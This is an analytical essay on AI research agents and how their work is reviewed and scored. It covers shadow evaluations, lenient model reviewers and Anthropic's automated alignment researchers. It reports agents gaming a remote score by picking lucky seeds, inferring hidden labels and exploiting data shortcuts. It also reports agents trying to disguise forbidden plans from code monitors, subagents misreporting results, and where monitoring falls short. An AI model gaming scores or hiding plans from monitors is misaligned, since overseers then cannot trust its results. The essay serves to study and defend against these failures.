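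### Faults that the agents found and did not fix

A review that finds the right faults is useful only if someone acts on them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observed how agents responded to reviews of their own drafts.

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, without seeing the paper, and its authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The authors know the question well, and the agent can't look up the answer. Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to TabPFN, a model for tables, no longer resemble the data it was built for.

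Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and credits for GPUs. It could send drafts to a separate session given only the PDF and a NeurIPS review form, and to three outside AI reviewing tools.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors gave the personas paper a 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the TabPFN paper a 1 ("Strong Reject"). They objected to badly chosen data, unsupported conclusions and nearly unreadable prose.

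The agents' own reviews had raised many of the same objections. For the personas paper, the expert complained that the traits under study "appear hand-picked", and the agent's final review used the same word. For the TabPFN paper, the expert called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed. The agent's review made the same point about the paper's six hand-designed statistics. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the separate review session never recommended acceptance.

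The agents mostly responded to reviews by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The TabPFN agent had rejected six approaches within its first fourteen hours and settled on a paper arguing that no such detector would work. It kept to that plan through ten rounds of review. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the draft again.

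In the training example, a reviewer might object that a gain on one test set does not show better mathematical reasoning. The agent can narrow the claim by adding "on this test set", or it can run four more test sets. Narrowing the claim takes a few seconds and makes it true, while running more tests might show whether the effect is real. An agent that always narrows the claim will end up with one that is accurate but hardly worth making, and both experts described something close to that.

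Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look better. The agents dropped their more attractive initial claims when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. After a bad review, the personas agent ran a stronger comparison that overturned its main claim. The agents seem to have acted on criticism that came with a specific check or experiment, but not on criticism that meant the whole approach was wrong.

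Part of the trouble was that the AI reviews mixed the experts' most serious objections with many minor comments, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents also had a choice of reviewers. In their final reports, both cited the verdict of the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, even though the other reviews were much worse. The task may also have contributed, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure.

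The evidence doesn't show that the agents' reviewer judged papers well. It rejected two bad papers, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. It was also more lenient than the experts, usually giving a "Weak Reject".

The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. In the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the team acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. They recruited collaborators with other views and released most of the underlying material. They also repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol. This agent also received rejections from its reviewer and produced a weak paper, and it used its whole budget in just over two days. The study covered only two questions and used models that newer ones have since replaced, so it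 is better evidence that this failure happens than of how common it is now.

### Approving unsound proposals

The reviewers in the shadow evaluations were fairly strict, but models are much less strict when they judge a research plan before anyone has run it. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026, keeping the hypothesis and planned experiments but removing the results. They called a proposal sound if ICLR reviewers had given the paper an average soundness score of 3 or more, and unsound if the average was 2 or less.

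On average, twelve models approved 74% of the unsound proposals and 92% of the sound ones. When the prompt told them to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the unsound proposals but also just 36% of the sound ones. Balanced accuracy was 59% with the first prompt and 58% with the stricter one, so on average the models became no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

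The strict prompt affected models very differently. GPT-5.4 was the best judge under the ordinary prompt, with a balanced accuracy of about 70%, but it rejected every proposal under the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 63% to 69%. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a prompt that makes one model suitably cautious will work for another.

The conference reviewers who supplied the labels had read the results, and may have called a plan unsound because it failed. Ho and colleagues therefore asked machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. Only one expert judged each proposal, so the study doesn't show how closely a second expert would have matched the first, and some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements.

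The models detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models have difficulty with subtler faults, which a competent research agent is also most likely to leave in its own plans.

### Lenient scores and uninformative scores

Model reviewers often give finished papers high marks too. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) had three models review 50 ICLR 2026 submissions in the same versions the original reviewers saw. The average score was 4.3 from human reviewers, 6.8 from GPT-5, and 7.9 from both Llama 4 and Qwen3.

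GPT-5's leniency is the less serious problem. Its scores correlated with the human averages at 0.62, so a conference could raise the passing mark and still get useful information from the scores. Llama 4 gave accepted papers an average of 8.00 and rejected papers 8.03, so no passing mark would separate the two groups. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports the same pattern in two other models, which gave clear rejections, borderline papers and clear acceptances average scores between 7.0 and 7.2. Human reviewers gave the three groups 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8.

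Not every model is lenient. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that, on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, Gemini was generous, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored rejected papers much as human reviewers did. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026), by Ravideshik and Kejriwal, three models gave papers written by four AI scientist systems average scores below 2 out of 5.

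Harsh scores can also be inaccurate. Ravideshik and Kejriwal had no human reviews for comparison, and took the agreement between Gemini and Claude (a correlation of 0.91) as validation. GPT-5.4's correlation with each of them was only about 0.32. Agreement between two models shows that they apply similar standards, but those standards could be wrong.

### The case for automated review

Human review is slow, expensive and inconsistent, so an automated reviewer doesn't have to be very good to be useful. The largest test so far took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that their system reviewed all 22,977 papers in under a day, for less than $1 each. It checked each paper in stages, could run code and search the web, and criticised its own draft review. It gave no scores or recommendations, and every paper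 still had at least two human reviewers.

In about 2,000 survey responses on the AI reviews, 54% called them useful and 20% did not. Respondents rated them above human reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and contain technical errors. The survey was voluntary, and authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers. Only 14% of the reviewers and conference officials said that the AI review changed their view of a paper.

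Models and people also raise many of the same points. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. An AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points a given human reviewer had made, and a second human raised 25.8%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect points than the best human reviewer, but their correct points were more often important and well supported. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, GPT-5 found 46% of the human concerns classed as essential and 12% of the minor ones.

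These results support using models to find possible faults more than they support letting models decide, as happened in the first round of review at Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI. Three models scored 253 complete submissions, and only the 79 that averaged at least 4 out of 6 went to human experts, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that the programme committee then considered the model and human reviews and accepted 48 papers.

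The screening saved the experts from reading 174 papers, so nobody knows how many of those were good. Sending the experts even 20 of the rejected papers, picked at random and mixed in with the ones that passed, would have given a first estimate.

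## What happens when agents optimise against an outside score

A developer can stop an agent from grading its own work by having a separate service score it. But if the agent can request unlimited scores, it can use each one to guide its next attempt. Eventually a high score may reflect luck or a flaw in the test more than a good method.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

Anthropic ran into this problem in an experiment that Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). Its agents, called automated alignment researchers (AARs), study how to make AI systems behave as people intend.

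The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. On the main task, the student had to learn to pick the better of two chatbot replies, using labels from a teacher that made many mistakes.

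The measure was performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. In the notation of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), slightly simplified, it is

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the accuracy that the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student scores the same as its teacher, and a negative PGR means it scores worse.

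Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 cumulative hours of work and cost about $18,000. With the accuracies in the example, those scores would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents. Two people working ten hours a day for a week would put in 140 hours, less than a fifth of the agents' total. The people were also tuning known methods, while the agents started with the code for those methods and could invent their own. But an agent cost only about $22 an hour, so a laboratory might reasonably care more about the result than about the hours.

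Wen and colleagues kept the correct labels for both the training and test data out of the agents' workspaces. An agent sent its predictions to a remote service, which returned a PGR, so the agents couldn't decide for themselves whether a method had worked.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents still found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some found patterns in the data that predicted the correct labels without help from the teacher. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest run. Others used the scores to work out some of the hidden labels.

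None of the researchers had predicted these hacks. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ones. A limit of about ten submissions over hundreds of hours suppressed the hacks, but under any practical limit the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same hacks.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, states that the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries. They had also chosen the chat data for the main search because it was harder to exploit than their mathematics and coding data. Both precautions make the 0.97 more credible, though it still depends on whether the researchers caught every hack that mattered.

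The agents received scores on the test data throughout the search. Wen and colleagues call this data "held-out" because no model trained on it, but they acknowledge that unlimited submissions had effectively turned it into a validation set.

### Results on other data and a production model

As a better test, Wen and colleagues applied two methods that the agents had found on the chat data to mathematics and coding. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still about double the human-tuned result. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on coding.

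The 0.94 is good evidence that the best method generalises beyond the chat data. Wen and colleagues say the other method failed because it relied heavily on the student's own predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between chat replies. The method raised the held-out evaluation score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

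That method corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the untrained student's own preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences badly by making the student choose A or B in a single token. Letting it reason first might have given a clearer signal, but they did not try this. Their explanation is plausible and resembles the one for the coding failure, where the method also depended on something the student could do on the original data but not on the new data.

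The production trial tested a method with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, not the agents' best result of 0.97. Anthropic's summary nevertheless calls the tested method the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's news report, *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, describes it as the winning method. Nobody has reported whether the method that scored 0.97 would help a production model.

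### Why the best of many scores is too high

An agent can get an inflated score even if it never looks for a loophole. Suppose it tries 150 training recipes that all have a true accuracy of 61%. It tests each on about 600 problems, so the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The agent then reports the best score.

For *N* equally good methods with independent, normally distributed errors, Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the winner's expected excess over its true accuracy as

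excess = *σ* × *m*ₙ,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise and *m*ₙ is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 150 methods, *m*ₙ is about 2.65.

| Equally good methods tried | Expected excess, in standard deviations | Expected best score if the truth is 61% and the noise is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 61.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 63.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 64.1% |
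| 50 | 2.25 | 65.5% |
| 150 | 2.65 | 66.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 67.5% |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that some excess remains for any distribution of errors, as long as the scores vary. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which describes a later AAR system, warns that its best result is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

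Testing the winning recipe once on 600 new problems removes the excess. Its expected score is then 61%, because the luck that made it win does not affect the new test. The new score still has a standard deviation of 2 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. A drop of 5 points on the new test is therefore not evidence that the agent cheated.

The excess also distorts forecasts. An agent that sees the score of 66.3% will probably be very confident that the recipe will beat the old 61% by at least 2 points on a new test, but the true chance is 16%.

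Choosing the highest score is still sensible when some methods really are better. Suppose the recipes' true accuracies also vary, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 150 scores will then be about 7.5 points above the average recipe's true accuracy, but the recipe with that score will really be only about 3.7 points better than average. A fresh test of that recipe would correct the improvement the agent reports, and the agent would still choose the same recipe.

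The fresh test works only if nobody uses its scores to make another selection. If a laboratory retests ten equally good finalists and reports the highest new score, the expected excess is again 3.1 points. If the agent sees the fresh score and continues its search, the test is no longer independent of that search.

Testing all the recipes on the same problems reduces the excess, because an unusually easy set of problems raises every score without affecting which recipe wins. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the excess is half as large. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the effect on eight configurations of a language model using 64 test questions. The best score was 18.9 points too high on average when each configuration answered its own eight questions, and 3.1 points too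 high when all of them answered all 64. Part of the improvement came from asking each configuration eight times as many questions.

Viakhirev and colleagues also proved a limit on the excess when the errors are not normally distributed. For 150 methods with independent errors and a standard deviation of 2 points, the limit is about 17 points, compared with 5.3 for normally distributed errors. The excess is largest when scores are usually slightly too low but occasionally far too high. A bug that sometimes inflates a score could produce such errors.

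### When repeated scoring does little harm

Some agents have used the same hidden data many times without much damage. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 past machine-learning competitions. In one version, the agents scored their own attempts on validation data that could change between attempts. In the other, an outside program scored every attempt on the same hidden data, and a second hidden set determined which attempt to submit.

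After 72 hours, the agents with outside scoring averaged the 76th percentile on the competition leaderboards, and agents that scored themselves averaged the 56th. Choosing the submission with the second hidden set was only marginally better than using the set that had guided the search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that earlier agents got worse over long runs mainly because their evaluations were noisy and inconsistent, not because they had memorised the data. Some of the noise came from bugs, including one that gave perfect validation scores however the data were split.

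*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports similar results on eight machine-learning tasks. Claude agents made up to several hundred attempts on each task and saw only the validation score. Their scores on a separate hidden set improved along with the validation score. The agents did just as well when told only whether an attempt had beaten the previous best.

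One-bit feedback also limits how misleading the validation score can be, because the final model can depend on the hidden data only through a sequence of yes-or-no answers, and the number of possible sequences is limited. With 50 attempts, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, Bertran and colleagues calculate that the first model's accuracy should be within 2.4 points of its validation score, and the seventh improvement's within 4.7 points. These limits hold simultaneously for all the improvements with 95% confidence, however the agent chooses its attempts.

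The size of the test probably explains much of the good result. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation examples for every task, so chance would move an accuracy score by less than a percentage point. By contrast, *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a coding agent that looked for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 computer tasks from only 32 of them. It had results from six models to check its estimates against, and over 34 attempts it overfitted to them. Its average error on those six fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while its error on a seventh, hidden model went from 3.90 to 4.00.

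The agent's instructions and what it can see also matter. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score whatever it took, 38 of 102 recorded models did more than 10% better on the validation data than on unseen data. The researchers then gave a new agent the training data and a description of each model's strategy, at most 128 tokens long. A description that short can't hold an advantage that comes from the particular validation examples. The new agent reproduced the validation result for none of the 38 models, but did so for 58 of the other 64.

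These results don't contradict Anthropic's. Bertran and colleagues looked for a gap between two random samples of the same data. That comparison can reveal a score that was lucky on one sample, but not a shortcut that works on both. Wen and colleagues found that shortcuts in their mathematics and coding data also worked on test questions they had chosen from different or harder sources.

### The Little Scientist's held-out scores

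The worse of two methods can also score higher even when the measurement has no noise. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) calls this an inversion, which occurs when a method raises the overall score by damaging its performance on cases that matter. Repeating the same measurement doesn't correct the choice, because the worse method scores higher each time.

For example, the agents that wrote Smith's DNA-pattern programs received scores from a benchmark of 15 datasets. Smith later tested programs from different stages of the search on 53 real datasets that had not guided it.

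In one run, an early program had an AUROC of 0.816 on the held-out data, and a program from the middle of the run had 0.844. The final program's AUROC fell to 0.699, although the benchmark score that the agent was optimising had kept rising and reached 1.019. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the benchmark score must have included something else, presumably the speed bonus in Smith's description of the feedback.

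Other systems that Smith ran on the same task failed in the same way. Programs with benchmark scores near 1 scored between 0.58 and 0.60 on the held-out data or found no patterns. One program with a benchmark score of 1.02 returned nothing on real DNA.

Selecting programs by benchmark score can lower their held-out score even without a feedback loop, in which an agent sees its score and adjusts the program to raise it. Smith tested this with two pools of programs that agents had written in a single attempt, with no earlier scores to learn from, by repeatedly drawing a number of programs from a pool and keeping the one with the highest benchmark score. As the number of programs drawn increased, the held-out score of the selected program fell in the first pool, while in the second it rose and then levelled off.

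Selection alone can therefore cause the failure, though it doesn't always. The decline in the first pool came from one program with the highest benchmark score but a poor held-out score. As Smith drew more programs, that one was more likely to be among them and be selected. The program with the best held-out score in either pool, 0.876, scored only 0.802 on the benchmark, so a laboratory that chose by the benchmark would probably have discarded it.

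Optimising against a small benchmark can still produce something useful. Before these experiments, Smith's agents had used feedback on 15 datasets to write a program called DALE. On 117 other datasets, for which the agents had received no feedback, DALE scored 0.837, compared with 0.797 for STREME, a standard tool for the task.

The highest held-out score in the study, 0.882, came from a system that evolves programs by repeatedly changing and selecting them. When Smith ran the same set-up twice more, the resulting programs scored 0.805 and 0.702. The first program may well be good, but Smith picked it for having the highest of several hundred held-out scores, so it needs a fresh test.

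## Designs that give proposing, running and judging to different parties

Outside scoring keeps a research agent from grading its own work, but the agent may still choose the question, rerun an experiment after an unlucky result or decide which results to publish. Computer-security specialists have turned separation of duties, a practice from accounting, into rules about who can access what.

### From purchase orders to access rights

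David Clark and David Wilson brought the accountants' rule into computer security in 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that military security was mostly about keeping secrets, whereas businesses cared more about keeping their records correct. A company can split a purchase into ordering the goods, recording their arrival, recording the invoice and approving the payment. An employee who controls all four steps can pay a friend's firm for goods that never arrive. If a different person controls each step, employees would have to conspire to commit the same fraud.

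Clark and Wilson also proposed that whoever writes or certifies a program that changes the records should not be allowed to run it. An equivalent rule in research would stop an agent from scoring its own model with evaluation code it wrote.

The US standards agency NIST lists separation of duties as control AC-5 in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Under this control, an organisation first identifies the duties that different people should hold, then sets access rights to match. The second step is easy to neglect with AI agents. An agent that has been prompted not to touch the score file can still do so unless file permissions prevent it.

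NIST adds that the people who manage access should not also manage the audit records. It describes separation as a protection against abuse "without collusion", so two parties who cooperate can still defeat it. Separation may also fail without cooperation when both parties are sessions of the same model, because they can make the same mistake independently.

### How much blinding changes a verdict in medicine

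Some medical trials have had the same patients assessed both by people who knew which treatment each patient received and by blinded assessors, who did not. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) compared the two groups' verdicts in 21 trials with 4,391 patients, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed or how well a patient could function.

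The comparison uses odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of patients for whom treatment failed divided by the number for whom it didn't. The odds ratio is the treatment group's odds divided by the control group's, so a ratio below 1 means the treatment helped. On average, the non-blinded odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96).

Suppose half of the control patients fail and blinded assessors find an odds ratio of 0.8, so 44% of the treated patients fail. With the average bias, non-blinded assessors would find an odds ratio of 0.51, or 34% failing. The apparent benefit would grow from about 6 percentage points to about 16.

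Non-blinded assessors were more optimistic than blinded assessors about both groups, especially the patients who received the experimental treatment. They recorded 35% fewer failures in the treatment groups and 18% fewer in the control groups.

The bias came from few patients. In the 12 trials with suitable data, the two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and reclassifying a median of 3% of them would have removed the difference between the two results. High agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that both are unbiased, because their disagreements may all favour the same side. In the training example, excluding one of five runs was enough to change the verdict.

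Other comparisons have found a smaller effect from blinding outcome assessors. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* covers 858 trials and reports the same estimates of harm whether or not the assessors were blinded (ratio 1.00, interval 0.94 to 1.07). The estimates did change when patients or health care providers knew the treatment, so the method could detect some effects of blinding. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives a ratio of 1.01 for four studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes.

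These results come from comparing different trials, which can differ in many ways besides blinding. Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared verdicts within the same trials, which is a more reliable test. *The impact of blinding on trial results* therefore rates the evidence of bias as moderately certain when it comes from within-trial comparisons and less certain when it comes from comparisons between trials. Side effects may also be a poor test of this bias, since an assessor who hopes a drug works has no particular reason to look for or overlook a rash.

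The 36% exaggeration applies to verdicts that require judgement, because Hróbjartsson and colleagues included no trials with clearly objective outcomes such as death. By the same reasoning, someone who decides whether a training run was defective needs blinding, but a script that checks whether 1.78 is at least 2 doesn't.

A separate judge who expects the new recipe to win may still be lenient toward it if they can see which runs used it. To blind the judge, a laboratory could label the recipes A and B and hide the final accuracies until the judge has decided which runs to exclude.

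### Anthropic's August 2026 system, step by step

Anthropic's second AAR system separates many of these jobs. Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user over the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods that each had to run in about 30 minutes on one GPU.

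The researchers chose the benchmarks and the scoring rule. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's score on each was how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which discouraged them from sacrificing one benchmark for another. For example, a method that closes 40% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.40, while one that closes 90% on two and nothing on the third scores 0, although its ordinary average is 0.60.

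Before training a model, an agent wrote a "mini-paper" describing the method, data, settings and reasons to expect an improvement. The system froze this text before any result existed and later posted it beside the score, so the agent couldn't change its rationale afterwards.

The mini-paper records what the agent planned and why, but it is only part of a registration because it includes no threshold for success and no probability showing how confident the agent was. Adding a field for a forecast would have taken almost no effort and would have given the researchers a large set of predictions to score.

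Two monitors then read the code. One checked that the method used no benchmark data and no training text from the agent itself or a stronger model. The other compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected the method if the code did something materially different or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work.

Approval applied only to the exact code the monitors had read, so the agent needed new approval after any edit. The evaluator did not score unapproved code. Otherwise, an agent could have gotten approval for a harmless version and then run a different one.

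The agent then gave its trained model to a separate evaluator, which returned the scores. In the earlier weak-to-strong experiment, agents submitted predictions and used the scores to work out some of the hidden labels. Submitting a model makes this much harder, because the agent never sees the test questions.

Another benchmark for each failure stayed hidden from the agents throughout. Its data belonged to a separate user account, and the operating system prevented the agents' account from reading them. The researchers used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they describe it as a validation set.

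Petri, an automated auditing tool, was reserved for the final test. A language model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a language model also grades the conversation. The Petri scores were not used to select a method in the main experiments.

### What the ten runs found

The top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and improved the Petri scores in almost every comparison.

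The audit also suggests that agents may have made methods little safer by moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top. For each of two failures, Chen and colleagues audited four methods at several ranks, scoring them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For deception, a method near the bottom scored 8.1, one in the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the corresponding scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the improvement had come by the middle of the leaderboard, but the researchers acknowledge that four methods per failure are too few to show that the gains stop there.

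An independent evaluator can't make up for a narrow question. When a team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 12%.

Loose thresholds also weaken the design. A method failed the capability check only if its confidence interval on a test of general ability fell entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could lose roughly 11 points and still pass, so the check could rule out only a collapse in ability. The reported methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, and by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them.

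A stricter limit had more effect in a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, where twelve agents worked together on ten failures. The best method scored 48.0, but the system rejected it because it made the model refuse harmless requests more often. The best method that passed scored 21.6. If the agents had controlled the limit, they could have more than doubled their score by loosening it.

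After the main runs, another layer of monitoring examined the full record of each attempt, including the agent's written reasoning. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), which the researchers excluded. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it used training data built to resemble a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

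A better evaluator could prevent the most common kind of cheating, without having to detect it, by averaging all the scores for an unchanged method. Resubmitting would then make the estimate more accurate instead of giving the agent another chance at a lucky score.

### Where that system's separation is incomplete

Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and made the final decision about suspected cheating. If Opus 4.8 mistakes training examples that closely imitate a benchmark for generic ones when proposing a method, it may make the same mistake when monitoring for cheating, even in a separate session.

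The 2.4% therefore includes only the cheating that Claude models detected. If they missed half of it, the true figure would be 4.9%. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents did not try hard to avoid detection, and an agent more strongly driven to score well might be harder to catch.

Language models also graded some of the benchmarks. An agent can raise such a score by training a model to write in a style the grader scores highly, without making the model any safer. Petri has a similar weakness, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted the conversations and graded them. None of the confirmed cheating involved manipulating a grader, but a method can exploit a grader's preferences without the agent intending it.

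The researchers also tried the approach on a more capable model, but without a final audit. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on a Petri-based measure of alignment, close to the released model's 72%. But the agent had spent about 60 hours optimising for that measure, so the measure could no longer serve as an independent test.

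### A lighter protocol from economics

A single researcher can get some of the same protection with four files. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, adapted a coding loop released by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The files contain the instructions, the fixed evaluator, the only script the agent may change, and a log of every attempt and its score. The data for a final test stay outside the agent's workspace until the search ends.

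Shin tried this on the problem of combining professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The agent had to find a rule for tuning an existing method that drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the others towards equality. It made about 200 attempts in each of three runs, and the evaluator scored them on data from 1999 to 2016. All three runs produced a method that beat a simple average of the forecasts.

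Shin then tested the three methods on data from 2017 to 2025. The first run's method had cut the error by 14% during the search, but cut it by only about 5% on the later data. The second run's reduction fell from 49% to 19%. The third run's method had cut the error by 19% during the search, but on the later data its error was 9% higher than the simple average's. The later period has only 36 quarters, so even the second run's advantage could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

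According to the logs, the agent also drifted from the question. In the first two runs it switched to other methods, and a correction for recent forecasting bias accounts for most of the second run's success on the later data. The third run stayed closest to the assigned method and did worst. A fixed evaluator rewards any script that scores well, whether or not it answers the original question, so someone still has to read the log to check that it does.

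In Shin's set-up, the agent keeps the log, so it could hide an attempt by leaving it out. The saved code history preserves only the versions that the agent retained. This goes against the spirit of NIST's advice about audit records. The evaluator would be a better record-keeper because every attempt must go through it to get a score.

Shin also warns that the language model may have learned about the test period during training. The cleanest remedy is to freeze the script and wait to test it on future quarters. For a machine-learning experiment, somebody could write new test problems after the search has finished, which is quicker.

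### What a registration must fix

Neither system records how likely the agent thought its method was to succeed. Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents covers most of what a fuller registration needs. Adapted to the experiment on ordering training problems by difficulty, it would fix the following before training starts:

- the exact version of the small model, the training code, the random seeds and the limits on time and retries
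- the full text of every prompt, if a language model helps to sort or grade the problems
- the outcome, which is the mean difference in accuracy on the same 1,000 problems across five runs of each recipe
- the decision rule, which is that the event occurs if the mean gain is at least 2 percentage points
- the rule for exclusions, for example that every run that finishes counts and that a crashed run gets one replacement with the next seed on the list
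- the judge's model version and prompt, and what happens if it refuses to answer or two judges disagree
- the pilot history, including how many recipes the agent has already tried and which results it has seen
- any planned changes, such as a switch to harder problems if the current recipe scores above 90%
- every variant that the executor will run, with a commitment to report them all
- which analyses test the hypothesis and which merely explore the data.

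A laboratory that scores forecasts would add the agent's probability, in a field that the executor and the judge can't read.

Horton and colleagues doubt the value of preregistration when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more. But a registration restrains an agent only if somebody can check that the registration came before the experiment.

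Vaccaro's template asks researchers to attest that they haven't started collecting data. When the researcher is an agent, a laboratory can check this claim because the experiments run on computers it controls. It can compare the registration time with its records of earlier jobs to see whether the agent had already tried the recipe.

### Who should hold each power

The table divides an experiment into seven powers. The last column gives one example of what can go wrong when the party holding that power also holds another.

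| Power | Who should hold it | What fails if two powers are joined |
|---|---|---|
| Write the question | The research agent | If it also sets the threshold, it can register an event that is almost certain |
| Set the threshold | The person who will use the result | If this person has already read the raw result, the threshold can be chosen to fit it |
| Run the experiment | An executor that hasn't seen the forecast | If it also reaches the verdict, it can exclude the runs that spoil the result |
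| Read the raw result | A scoring program that stores every result | If the executor controls this step, it can rerun the experiment and keep the luckiest score |
| Reach the verdict | A program for the threshold, and a judge with no stake in the forecast for matters of judgement | If the judge also wrote the question, it may favour its own idea |
| Publish | A registry that releases every result automatically | If the research agent publishes, it can leave out its failures |
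| Amend the record | A record-keeper who can add entries but not delete any | If the research agent can amend it, "at least 2 points" can become "at least 1.5" |

The table omits forecasting because a forecast that nobody involved can see doesn't affect the experiment. Any number of agents can make one, including the agent that proposed the idea.

One party can hold several of the seven powers. For example, a single program can read the result, apply the threshold and publish the verdict, since it gains nothing from any outcome. But the agent that made the forecast must not be able to edit it.

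In the training experiment, the research agent proposes the new ordering and forecasts an 80% chance of success. The head of the team that would adopt the recipe sets the threshold at 2 points, because a smaller gain wouldn't justify the work of switching. An executor that hasn't seen the forecast trains five models with each recipe, and the scoring program stores their accuracies.

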